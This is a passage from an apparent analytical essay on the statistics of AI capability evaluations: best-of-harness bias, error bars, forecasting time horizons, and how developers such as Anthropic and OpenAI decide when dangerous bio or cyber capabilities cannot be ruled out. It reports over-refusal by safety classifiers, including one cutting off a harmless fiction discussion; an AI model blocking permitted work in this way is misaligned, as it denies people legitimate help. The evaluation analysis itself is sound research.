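Testers often try several harnesses and report the highest score. Suppose they try five equally good harnesses on Model L, so the scores differ only by luck. The true success rate is 50% with each harness, and each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, about what 280 independent tasks would give. On average, the highest of five draws from a bell curve is 1.16 standard errors above the centre, so the expected reported score is 50 + 1.16 × 3, or about 53.5%. With ten harnesses, the highest is 1.54 standard errors above the centre, and the expected score is about 54.6%.

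The usual error bar doesn't account for selecting the best of several harnesses. The 95% interval for a single harness has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true value, but for the best of ten harnesses, the chance is about 22%.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If every harness attempts the same tasks, an unusually easy sample raises all the scores together, so this shared error does not add to the inflation from picking the highest score. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

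| Set-ups tried | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.7% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 53.3% |
| 27 | 56.0% | 54.2% |

The correlation is hard to estimate in practice. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied five versions of one small language model and found a correlation of 0.46 when they resampled individual questions but 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the benchmarks. An outsider who doesn't know how many versions a company tried, or how similar they were, can only work out how much hidden selection would erase a claimed lead.

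Testers can avoid the bias by measuring the winning harness again on tasks that played no part in choosing it. With 280 tasks, they might use 80 to choose a harness and 200 to measure it. The standard error rises from 3 points to 3.5, but the expected score goes back to 50%. If the chosen harness really is better, the new score still reflects that improvement, without the inflation from luck. A safety reviewer who wants the strongest harness should do this too, and add any safety margin afterwards.

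This bias can arise on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the Arena allowed a few companies to test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

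To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size is unsurprising, but a company could have published the higher score and ranked above those four models even though its model was no better. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions. If so, publishing the better one would be reasonable, though its rating would probably still be too high.

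The experiment included only two pairs. The paper also simulates larger searches, but its figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so the live results are better evidence. The calculation for harnesses gives a rough idea of how large the overestimate could be. If 27 equally good versions had independent errors and a standard error of 11 points each, about that of the identical copies, the best would score about 22 points too high.

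Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They also found that companies could gain by training on Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from 0% to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The model's score would therefore overstate its general improvement even if it had not memorised any answers.

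### Error bars for related tasks

If METR's runs, six at each of 170 tasks, were all independent, a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With m runs per task and a correlation of r between them, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

If r is 0.6, the variance is four times as large and the standard error doubles to 3.1 points. If the model solves each task either every time or never, six runs give no more information than one, and the standard error is 3.8 points.

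*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to apply this kind of correction to AI tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for the calculations, says the corrected standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. An error bar three times as wide means the test contains only a ninth as much independent information as it seemed to. Similar tasks need the same correction, because ten variations on one server fault are closer to one independent task than to ten.

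When two models attempt the same tasks, testers should calculate the difference in their scores task by task, so that variation in difficulty that affects both models cancels out. Yang and Chen did this for 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, another public ranking. Only three pairs had a gap large enough to count as statistical evidence that the higher-ranked model was better, even before adjusting for private selection.

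Small tests need different formulas for error bars. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against basing error bars on a bell curve when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and one of its examples has only 20 questions. If a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, the standard formula gives a 95% range of 85% to 105%, while Wilson's method, an alternative for small samples, gives 76% to 99%.

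Random error in the human timings adds further uncertainty to time horizons. ErnestScribbler found that including it widened the confidence intervals by 14%. None of these corrections addresses bias. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error, but it wouldn't remove 5 points that bad marking had added to the score.

### What bias does to a trend

Suppose the strongest model today has a true horizon of 3 hours, and true horizons double every four months. They will reach 48 hours after four doublings, or 16 months. The next table shows what a forecaster would predict if the measurements were biased in different ways.

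| Measurement over the past year | Measured horizon today | Apparent doubling time | Predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 3 hours | 4 months | 16 months |
| Always half the true value | 1.5 hours | 4 months | 20 months |
| Accurate at first, half the true value by the end | 1.5 hours | 6 months | 30 months |
| Half the true value at first, accurate by the end | 3 hours | 3 months | 12 months |

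A constant twofold underestimate delays the predicted crossing by one doubling, but a growing underestimate distorts the forecast much more because it also makes progress look slower. In a year of four-month doublings, the true horizon rises eightfold. If the measurements capture the full horizon at the start of that year but only half of it at the end, the measured horizon rises only fourfold. That is two doublings, so a four-month doubling time looks like a six-month one. The last row could describe testers who get better at elicitation, since some of their own improvement would look like progress in the models.

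The same drift distorts slow trends more than fast ones. If horizons really doubled every seven months, but estimates of them went from accurate to half the true value over a year, the doubling time would appear to be nearly 17 months.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data suggests that errors in the human timings mostly act like a constant bias, since they hardly change the doubling time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. But the post could not test for one possible bias, that METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals. In that case, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, so recent models' estimated horizons would be too low and growth would look slower than it is.

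AISI's cyber estimates probably understate the horizon a well-funded attacker could reach, and the gap has probably widened. AISI holds the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, but it finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets.

Changing the test suite can create a jump in the series. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Testers can estimate the size of such a jump by running several older models on both suites. If they join the old results to the new ones without this comparison, they may mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the models.

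Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of capability, and that no such scale exists. Doubling a model's time horizon from one hour to two may not be the same improvement as doubling it from 20 hours to 40. This is a good reason not to treat a doubling time as the speed of AI progress in general. It matters less for predicting when models will reach a particular score on a particular test, because a forecaster can use the trend without assuming equal steps.

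### Publishing a distribution that others can check

A forecaster who has removed these biases should still publish a range of dates. Model L's current horizon is uncertain. Suppose the doubling time is also uncertain, with a median of 4 months and a 90% range of 2.7 to 6 months. If the two uncertainties are independent, the median wait for a 48-hour horizon is still about 16 months, with a 90% range of roughly 10 to 25 months.

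A network defender might prepare for the 10-month date. A company building a product that won't work until models reach 48 hours might plan for the 25-month date, to avoid running out of money. If the forecaster published only "10 months" as a cautious estimate, the company could not work out the median or the later date. The forecast would also be hard to judge afterwards, because nobody could tell a mistake from deliberate caution.

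If a forecaster gives a full distribution, anyone can check whether about nine in ten of their 90% ranges contain the outcome. This takes time because it requires many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten independent ranges would have a 7% chance that seven or fewer contain the outcome. Forecasts about AI in the same year also tend to be wrong together, so ten of them are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

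AISI's cyber trend shows how quickly such estimates can go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same figure for performance in some areas. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time for cyber tasks to 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

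To check how much the 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model, AISI left out single models and got estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This isn't a forecast range, because it doesn't include the possibility that the pace will change. AISI described its curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction, so scoring it as a failed forecast would be unfair. AISI was also unsure whether the two models marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

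The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports estimates that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made using METR's method. The doubling time was 9.8 months with data since 2019 and 5.7 months with data since 2024. A forecaster should give some probability to both trends, because either could better describe the next year.

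In December 2026, Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reported that two models had passed AISI's hardest network test. According to the UK's AI minister, nobody had expected any model to pass it until the following year. This looks like another underestimate, but it is hard to judge how serious the error was without knowing what probability forecasters had given to a pass by December. A 1% forecast would suggest a serious mistake, but a 30% forecast would not.

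A forecast about AI research also seems to have been too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but the two ranges meet at 1.3.

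METR gave reasons why its figure might be too high or too low. It might be too high because the index behind it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and because progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. It could be too low as a guide to the future if further automation speeds up research even more. An estimate with these reasons attached is more useful to a forecaster than a single cautious number, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

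People can also disagree about whether a forecast was too high or too low. Zvi writes that METR's finding puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. Naam argues that the same scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. They could both be right, because Zvi is looking at the speedup in research and Naam at how long agents can work reliably. Forecasters should name the measure that will settle a forecast when they publish it.

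In most of these cases, forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests. This is a reason to widen the forecast ranges, especially towards faster progress. It does not justify shifting every forecast earlier by a fixed amount, because the cases are few and closely related, and surprises are more likely to make the news.

### If elicitation is never complete

A capability estimate can be unbiased if its target is performance at a stated level of effort, such as the token limit AISI uses. If the target is instead the best performance that any method could produce, every score will be too low by an unknown amount, because testers never find everything a model can do.

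The effort could include people's work as well as computing power. For instance, the estimand might be the average success rate that teams of two competent engineers would reach after two weeks with $10,000 of computing. Testers could give the model to several such teams, chosen without regard to how well they were likely to do, and average their success rates. That average would be an unbiased estimate even though each team would miss something, because the estimand allows for such misses.

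This estimate does not establish the model's limits. AISI says models can do more than they show with its simple harness and limit of 2.5 million tokens. In its simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A safety reviewer who treated the estimate at 2.5 million tokens as an upper bound could badly underestimate what a patient attacker could do with the model.

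The stated effort can also stop matching how people use models. If computing becomes cheaper, users will use more tokens on each task, and a series of results at a fixed token budget will become less representative of ordinary use. Testers could raise the budget every year to match typical use, but the trend would then combine better models with bigger budgets. Testing each model at several budgets and publishing all the results would let readers follow whichever series they need.

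An equal budget does not guarantee equal effort either. A simple harness may suit one model and handicap another, so the comparison may be accurate for that harness but misleading about the models. A limit that keeps a test difficult this year may also not keep it difficult next year. AISI found that without its limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could hardly measure the model's capability beyond those tasks.

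A forecaster who needs to know how a model would perform with fuller elicitation can estimate what the tests missed, as the testers did when they raised Model L's median from 3 hours to 3.9. Both figures can be unbiased in the median sense because they estimate different quantities. The testers measured the 3 hours, but the 3.9 also depends on their judgement of what they missed.

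## Deciding when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

With the allowance for better elicitation, Model L has a 19% chance of exceeding the regulator's 6-hour threshold. It is probably below the threshold, but nobody could call it clearly below. A developer or regulator with a result like this has four choices:

1. Add the stronger safeguards now, as if the model had crossed the threshold.
2. Hold the model back and test it further.
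3. Release it to a restricted group while testing continues.
4. Proceed without the safeguards.

Developers often describe such a result by saying that they "cannot rule out" the capability. Taken literally, this is true of every model, because no test brings the probability down to zero. Under the decision rule, a reviewer with a cost ratio of 50 should act if the probability is above about 2%, and one with a ratio of 5 only if it is above about 17%. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase unless they know the evidence behind it.

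### How developers have used the phrase

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that crossed it needed a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

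In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed it. As evidence for the decision, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not come close to the threshold. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the same month, quotes a starker warning from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that the company's modelling suggested someone might manage to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu".

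The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. It planned to keep testing and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic still treated the threshold as provisionally crossed for its newer models and said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed it.

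OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, and again in August with GPT-5. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met this standard but treated the model as High as a precaution. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical survey from the AI Lab Watch blog, notes that Google DeepMind and xAI also began saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biology capabilities. By then, leading models outscored almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. The survey argues that the companies had earlier denied such capabilities in models whose test results did not support the denial, which would mean the precaution came late.

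OpenAI gave its first precautionary High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to the model's system card. One way for a model to qualify as High is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Results collected by Anterola and colleagues show why the rating was uncertain. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 11 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate was still 26%. In April, GPT-5.5 finished the attack twice in ten attempts, so the earlier precaution gave OpenAI about two months of practice with the safeguards before a model more clearly needed them.

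The next case moved faster. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Astra's later success against AISI's simulated company network is consistent with the Critical rating, although a simulation cannot show how the model would perform against many real systems.

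OpenAI took 25 days to go from doubt to a definite rating in cybersecurity, while Anthropic's doubt about biology lasted at least eleven months. A likely reason is that testers can repeat a simulated cyberattack many times in a week, whereas the laboratory work that a biology test is meant to represent takes weeks or months.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic (2026) discusses this difficulty when explaining a major policy revision that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear event that persuaded other developers and governments to act. Instead, as its models approached some thresholds, there was substantial doubt about whether they had passed them.

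Biology is its example of this "zone of ambiguity". After its models passed most of the quick tests, Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, which a high cost ratio would justify, but found that the same uncertain evidence did little to persuade others.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The old policy required Anthropic to keep risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, although it allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against novices making known weapons. For more dangerous capabilities,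 it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. It now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. In one, it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Its reason is that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

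The old rule required safeguards whenever there was doubt about a model's capability, but the new one releases Anthropic from its promise to delay whenever there is doubt about competitors. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

The news site Transformer headlined its coverage of the revision *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anterola and colleagues object that Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders cannot check its decision. They also criticise Anthropic for dropping cyberattacks from the policy without ever setting a threshold for them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, three times as often as GPT-5.5, yet only OpenAI had a formal threshold that triggered a response. The AI Lab Watch survey predicted in 2025 that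 companies would probably abandon their plans for very strong security because of the cost, and the revision partly confirms this.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company may prevent little harm if others carry on. But the argument is about whether acting is worthwhile, and is not a reason to lower the estimate of what a model can do.

By July 2026 Anthropic had made two of its thresholds more specific. The threshold for novel weapons had referred to giving "significant help", and Anthropic had conceded that many models already did so in the literal sense. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces this with a test of whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. The new wording is clearer, but outsiders have reason to check any threshold that a developer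 rewrites as its models approach it.

The new threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. METR's October 2026 estimate for well-defined tasks is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Because that range extends both below and above a doubling, even this more specific threshold leaves room for doubt.

### A laboratory trial with an unclear result

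Anthropic supported a trial meant to reduce the uncertainty about biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and trained them for four hours in using language models. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

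The trial's main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that many experts had expected a larger effect.

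Too few people finished for this comparison to establish much. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Suppose a reviewer had put the chance of a doubling at 19% before the trial. A non-significant result would lower that estimate only to about 14%, because such a trial would miss a real doubling about 64% of the time.

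Other results were more favourable to the language models. Participants with access to one were ahead at 21 of 22 stages of the work, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

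Suppose a regulator requires safeguards if a model at least doubles a novice's chance of success at such a task. A log-normal distribution with the same interval has a median of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.32 on the log scale. Under this distribution, the probability that the models help at all is 85%, close to the paper's 85.5%, and the probability that they meet the regulator's threshold is about 13%. The next table shows how the second probability changes with the threshold.

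| Invented threshold | Chance of exceeding it | Cost ratio at which the decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 1.4 |
| 2-fold | 13% | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 0.9% | 114 |

A regulator who thinks missing a dangerous capability is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should require safeguards at the twofold threshold, even though the trial found no significant effect on its main outcome.

The 13% figure applies to people like the participants, using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Two-fifths of the participants with language models never uploaded an image to them, and a more skilled user might have got more help. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real project would be harder for a novice to complete.

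Much stronger models have appeared since. Four leading models came out during the trial, a member of the team notes in an article for METR (2026). If newer models or more practised users raised the uplift by just 30%, the chance of exceeding the twofold threshold would be about 38%, and safeguards would be worthwhile at any cost ratio above 1.6. According to the article, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the trial. That was reasonable for the models tested, but the trial offers only weak reassurance about later ones.

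### What a false alarm costs

Developers have published little about the drawbacks of applying safeguards that a model doesn't need. The most visible drawback is that the model refuses legitimate work. Anthropic said in 2025 that its classifiers would inevitably block some harmless requests, but it expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It described the extra computing they needed as moderate. One reader of the AI Lab Watch survey reported that Claude Opus stopped mid-sentence while discussing how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, apparently because the setting included genetic engineering. A single report doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but a biologist who triggered the same filter could lose useful work. Anthropic reduces this problem by exempting vetted organisations from some of the filtering.

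Delay may be a greater burden. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. An eight-week trial would hold up the launch, and this one also took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Companies can avoid some of the delay by developing safeguards before they need them, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for acting early on Opus 4.

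Security costs depend heavily on the threshold. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, though it gives no figure. Its policy explanation cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A false alarm that required such security could prevent a release. The harm from a miss would probably be larger at that level too, so the cost ratio could be higher or lower than for ASL-3.

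Repeated false alarms can also make people stop believing warnings. A reviewer with a cost ratio of 50 is right to act on a 2% chance of danger, but about 49 out of 50 warnings at that level will be false alarms. When a trial with no significant main result follows a warning like Kaplan's, a sceptic may conclude that the warning was wrong, even though the trial left a real chance of a large effect. The evidence that false alarms erode trust in this way is thin. Anthropic's experience shows that uncertain warnings can fail to persuade people, but it doesn't show that earlier false alarms were the cause.

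### What further testing is worth

A developer should pay no more for a test than it would expect to save by knowing whether the model is dangerous. Model L, for example, has a 19% chance of being dangerous. Adding safeguards now has an expected cost of 0.81 false alarms, because there is an 81% chance that the model doesn't need them. At a cost ratio of 50, proceeding without them has an expected cost of 0.19 × 50, or 9.5 false alarms, so adding them is the better choice. A perfect test would eliminate the expected cost of 0.81 false alarms. If a false alarm costs $10 million, the test is therefore worth at most $8.1 million.

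In general, perfect information is worth the smaller of 1 − p and pR, where p is the probability of danger and R is the cost ratio. This is always less than the cost of one false alarm. For a given R, it is largest when p is 1/(1 + R), where the two choices are equally good.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test correctly clears 90% of models below the threshold, its value depends on what share of the dangerous models it catches.

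| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a reassuring result | Value of the test, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 1.3% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.73 |

A test that catches 90% of dangerous models is worth nothing to this regulator, because the safeguards would stay whatever the result. Even after a reassuring result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 2.5%, above the 2% at which the regulator should act. For a regulator with a cost ratio of 5, the same test would be worth 0.63 of a false alarm. The higher the cost of a miss, the more reliable a test must be before a reassuring result justifies removing safeguards.

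The laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds, so it could not have justified removing safeguards at a ratio of 50. It may still have been worth the $1.9 million it cost, because it gave researchers a baseline of what novices can do, which they can use to judge later models. A larger trial, or one with easier tasks that more people finished, would have been more useful for deciding whether to remove safeguards.

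### Safeguards while testing continues

Testing takes time, and a developer has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. Suppose Model L will be in use for a year and the cost of either mistake builds up evenly over the year. A perfect test would take three months and cost a tenth as much as a false alarm. The cost ratio is still 50.

| Choice | Expected cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|
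| No safeguards and no test | 9.5 |
| No safeguards during the test, then follow the result | 2.5 |
| Safeguards all year and no test | 0.81 |
| Safeguards during the test, then follow the result | 0.30 |

Interim safeguards are the best choice here because they prevent an expensive miss during the three months of testing, and the developer can remove them afterwards if they turn out to be unnecessary. If the test took more than about ten and a half months, keeping the safeguards all year and skipping the test would be cheaper.

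Interim safeguards plus testing are the best choice when a dangerous capability is already probable enough to act on and the test could change the decision soon enough to matter. The safeguards also have to work and be removable later. Anthropic planned this approach for Opus 4, but newer models replaced it before the company had settled whether it had the capability. METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, so that each result can inform decisions about several models.

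The METR article also argues that a few months at a higher level of risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards later. For Model L, accepting the extra risk would be the better choice only if missing a dangerous capability were less than about four times as bad as a false alarm. This approach would not work for a model with public weights, which has to be tested before publication.

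Restricting access makes sense when the safeguards are unproven. A developer can give the full capability to a few vetted users, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities, while it looks for ways around the safeguards. Withholding the model completely has much larger downsides, and is justified only if the available safeguards and restrictions would still leave too much risk.

### Deriving thresholds from expected harm

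In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed basing misuse thresholds on the harm a model is expected to add. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, then adjust for how widely available the model is.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some fraud, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly harm is $100 million. If a model raised the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the harm would be $180 million, so the model would add $80 million. If the chance that the model could do this were 19%, the expected addition would be about $15 million. A regulator could compare this figure with the cost of safeguards without first deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold.

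Anterola and colleagues apply the method to cybersecurity. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through an ordinary public service. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure that California law uses in defining catastrophic risk, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

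These numbers are only illustrative. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves, and they acknowledge that the legal figure applies to a single incident while theirs is a yearly total of mostly smaller crimes. Their total also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. If defence prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to about $31 billion, still far above $1 billion.

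Their proposed cyber threshold is much simpler than this calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per attempt. The calculation supports this threshold, but they say the threshold would stand even if the estimates of harm changed.

The rule also has a statistical weakness. It requires the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the specified method, a single success puts the limit above zero, however many runs fail. A short test could also miss a model that succeeds only occasionally. A regulator could fix both problems by choosing a minimum success rate that matters and requiring enough runs to detect it reliably.

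For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to set a numerical threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If AI raised the chance at one stage from 30% to 90%, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would triple. But an overall chance of 1 in 10,000 would rise to only 3 in 10,000. Whether this is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm a successful attack would do, and the paper does not estimate either.

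## Whether the evaluator or the decision-maker should add the caution

To be cautious, Model L's testers could count doubtful runs as successes, assume that attackers will find much better harnesses, and report a 95th percentile instead of a median. The regulator, unaware of this, might then add its own safety margin. If each side instead relies on the other to be cautious, neither may adjust the estimate.

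Philosophers of science have argued about a similar question since the 1950s. They call it the problem of inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists cannot leave it to others to weigh the consequences of error. Evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A tester who declares Model L below the 6-hour threshold makes the same kind of decision. The 19% chance of being wrong might be acceptable for a magazine comparing models,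 but it should concern a regulator worried about weapons.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, its verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be too cautious for every less demanding use. Jeffrey would have the laboratory give both of them the probability that the batch is safe. Likewise, Model L's testers would report only the 19%. A regulator with a cost ratio of 50 would then require safeguards, and a firm with a ratio of 2 would not.

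Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Model L's 19% probability depends on the testers' guess that better elicitation would multiply the horizon by about 1.3. With a central guess of 1.0 and the same spread, the probability would be 8%, and with 1.6 it would be 33%. A regulator with a cost ratio of 50 would require safeguards in all three cases, so the exact guess wouldn't change its decision. But a regulator with a ratio of 5 should act only above 17%, so its decision would depend on the testers' guess.

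If the evidence points to 1.3, an evaluator who guesses 1.6 to be on the safe side is making a judgement about costs rather than facts, and the regulator can't detect this from the probability alone.

### Judgements that come before the number

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that the costs of error matter long before anyone states a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for tumours. Pathologists have since classified the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times, with different results. In the last review, done in 1990 at the paper industry's request, seven experts could not readily agree, even with new standards meant to make classification clearer, and resorted to majority votes. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this review.

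A pathologist will make dioxin look safer than it is by treating every borderline growth as harmless, or more dangerous by treating every one as cancer. Hiding which rats received dioxin could spread these errors evenly between the groups, but the pathologists could recognise slides from the two higher doses by the visible liver damage, and those slides included most of the borderline cases.

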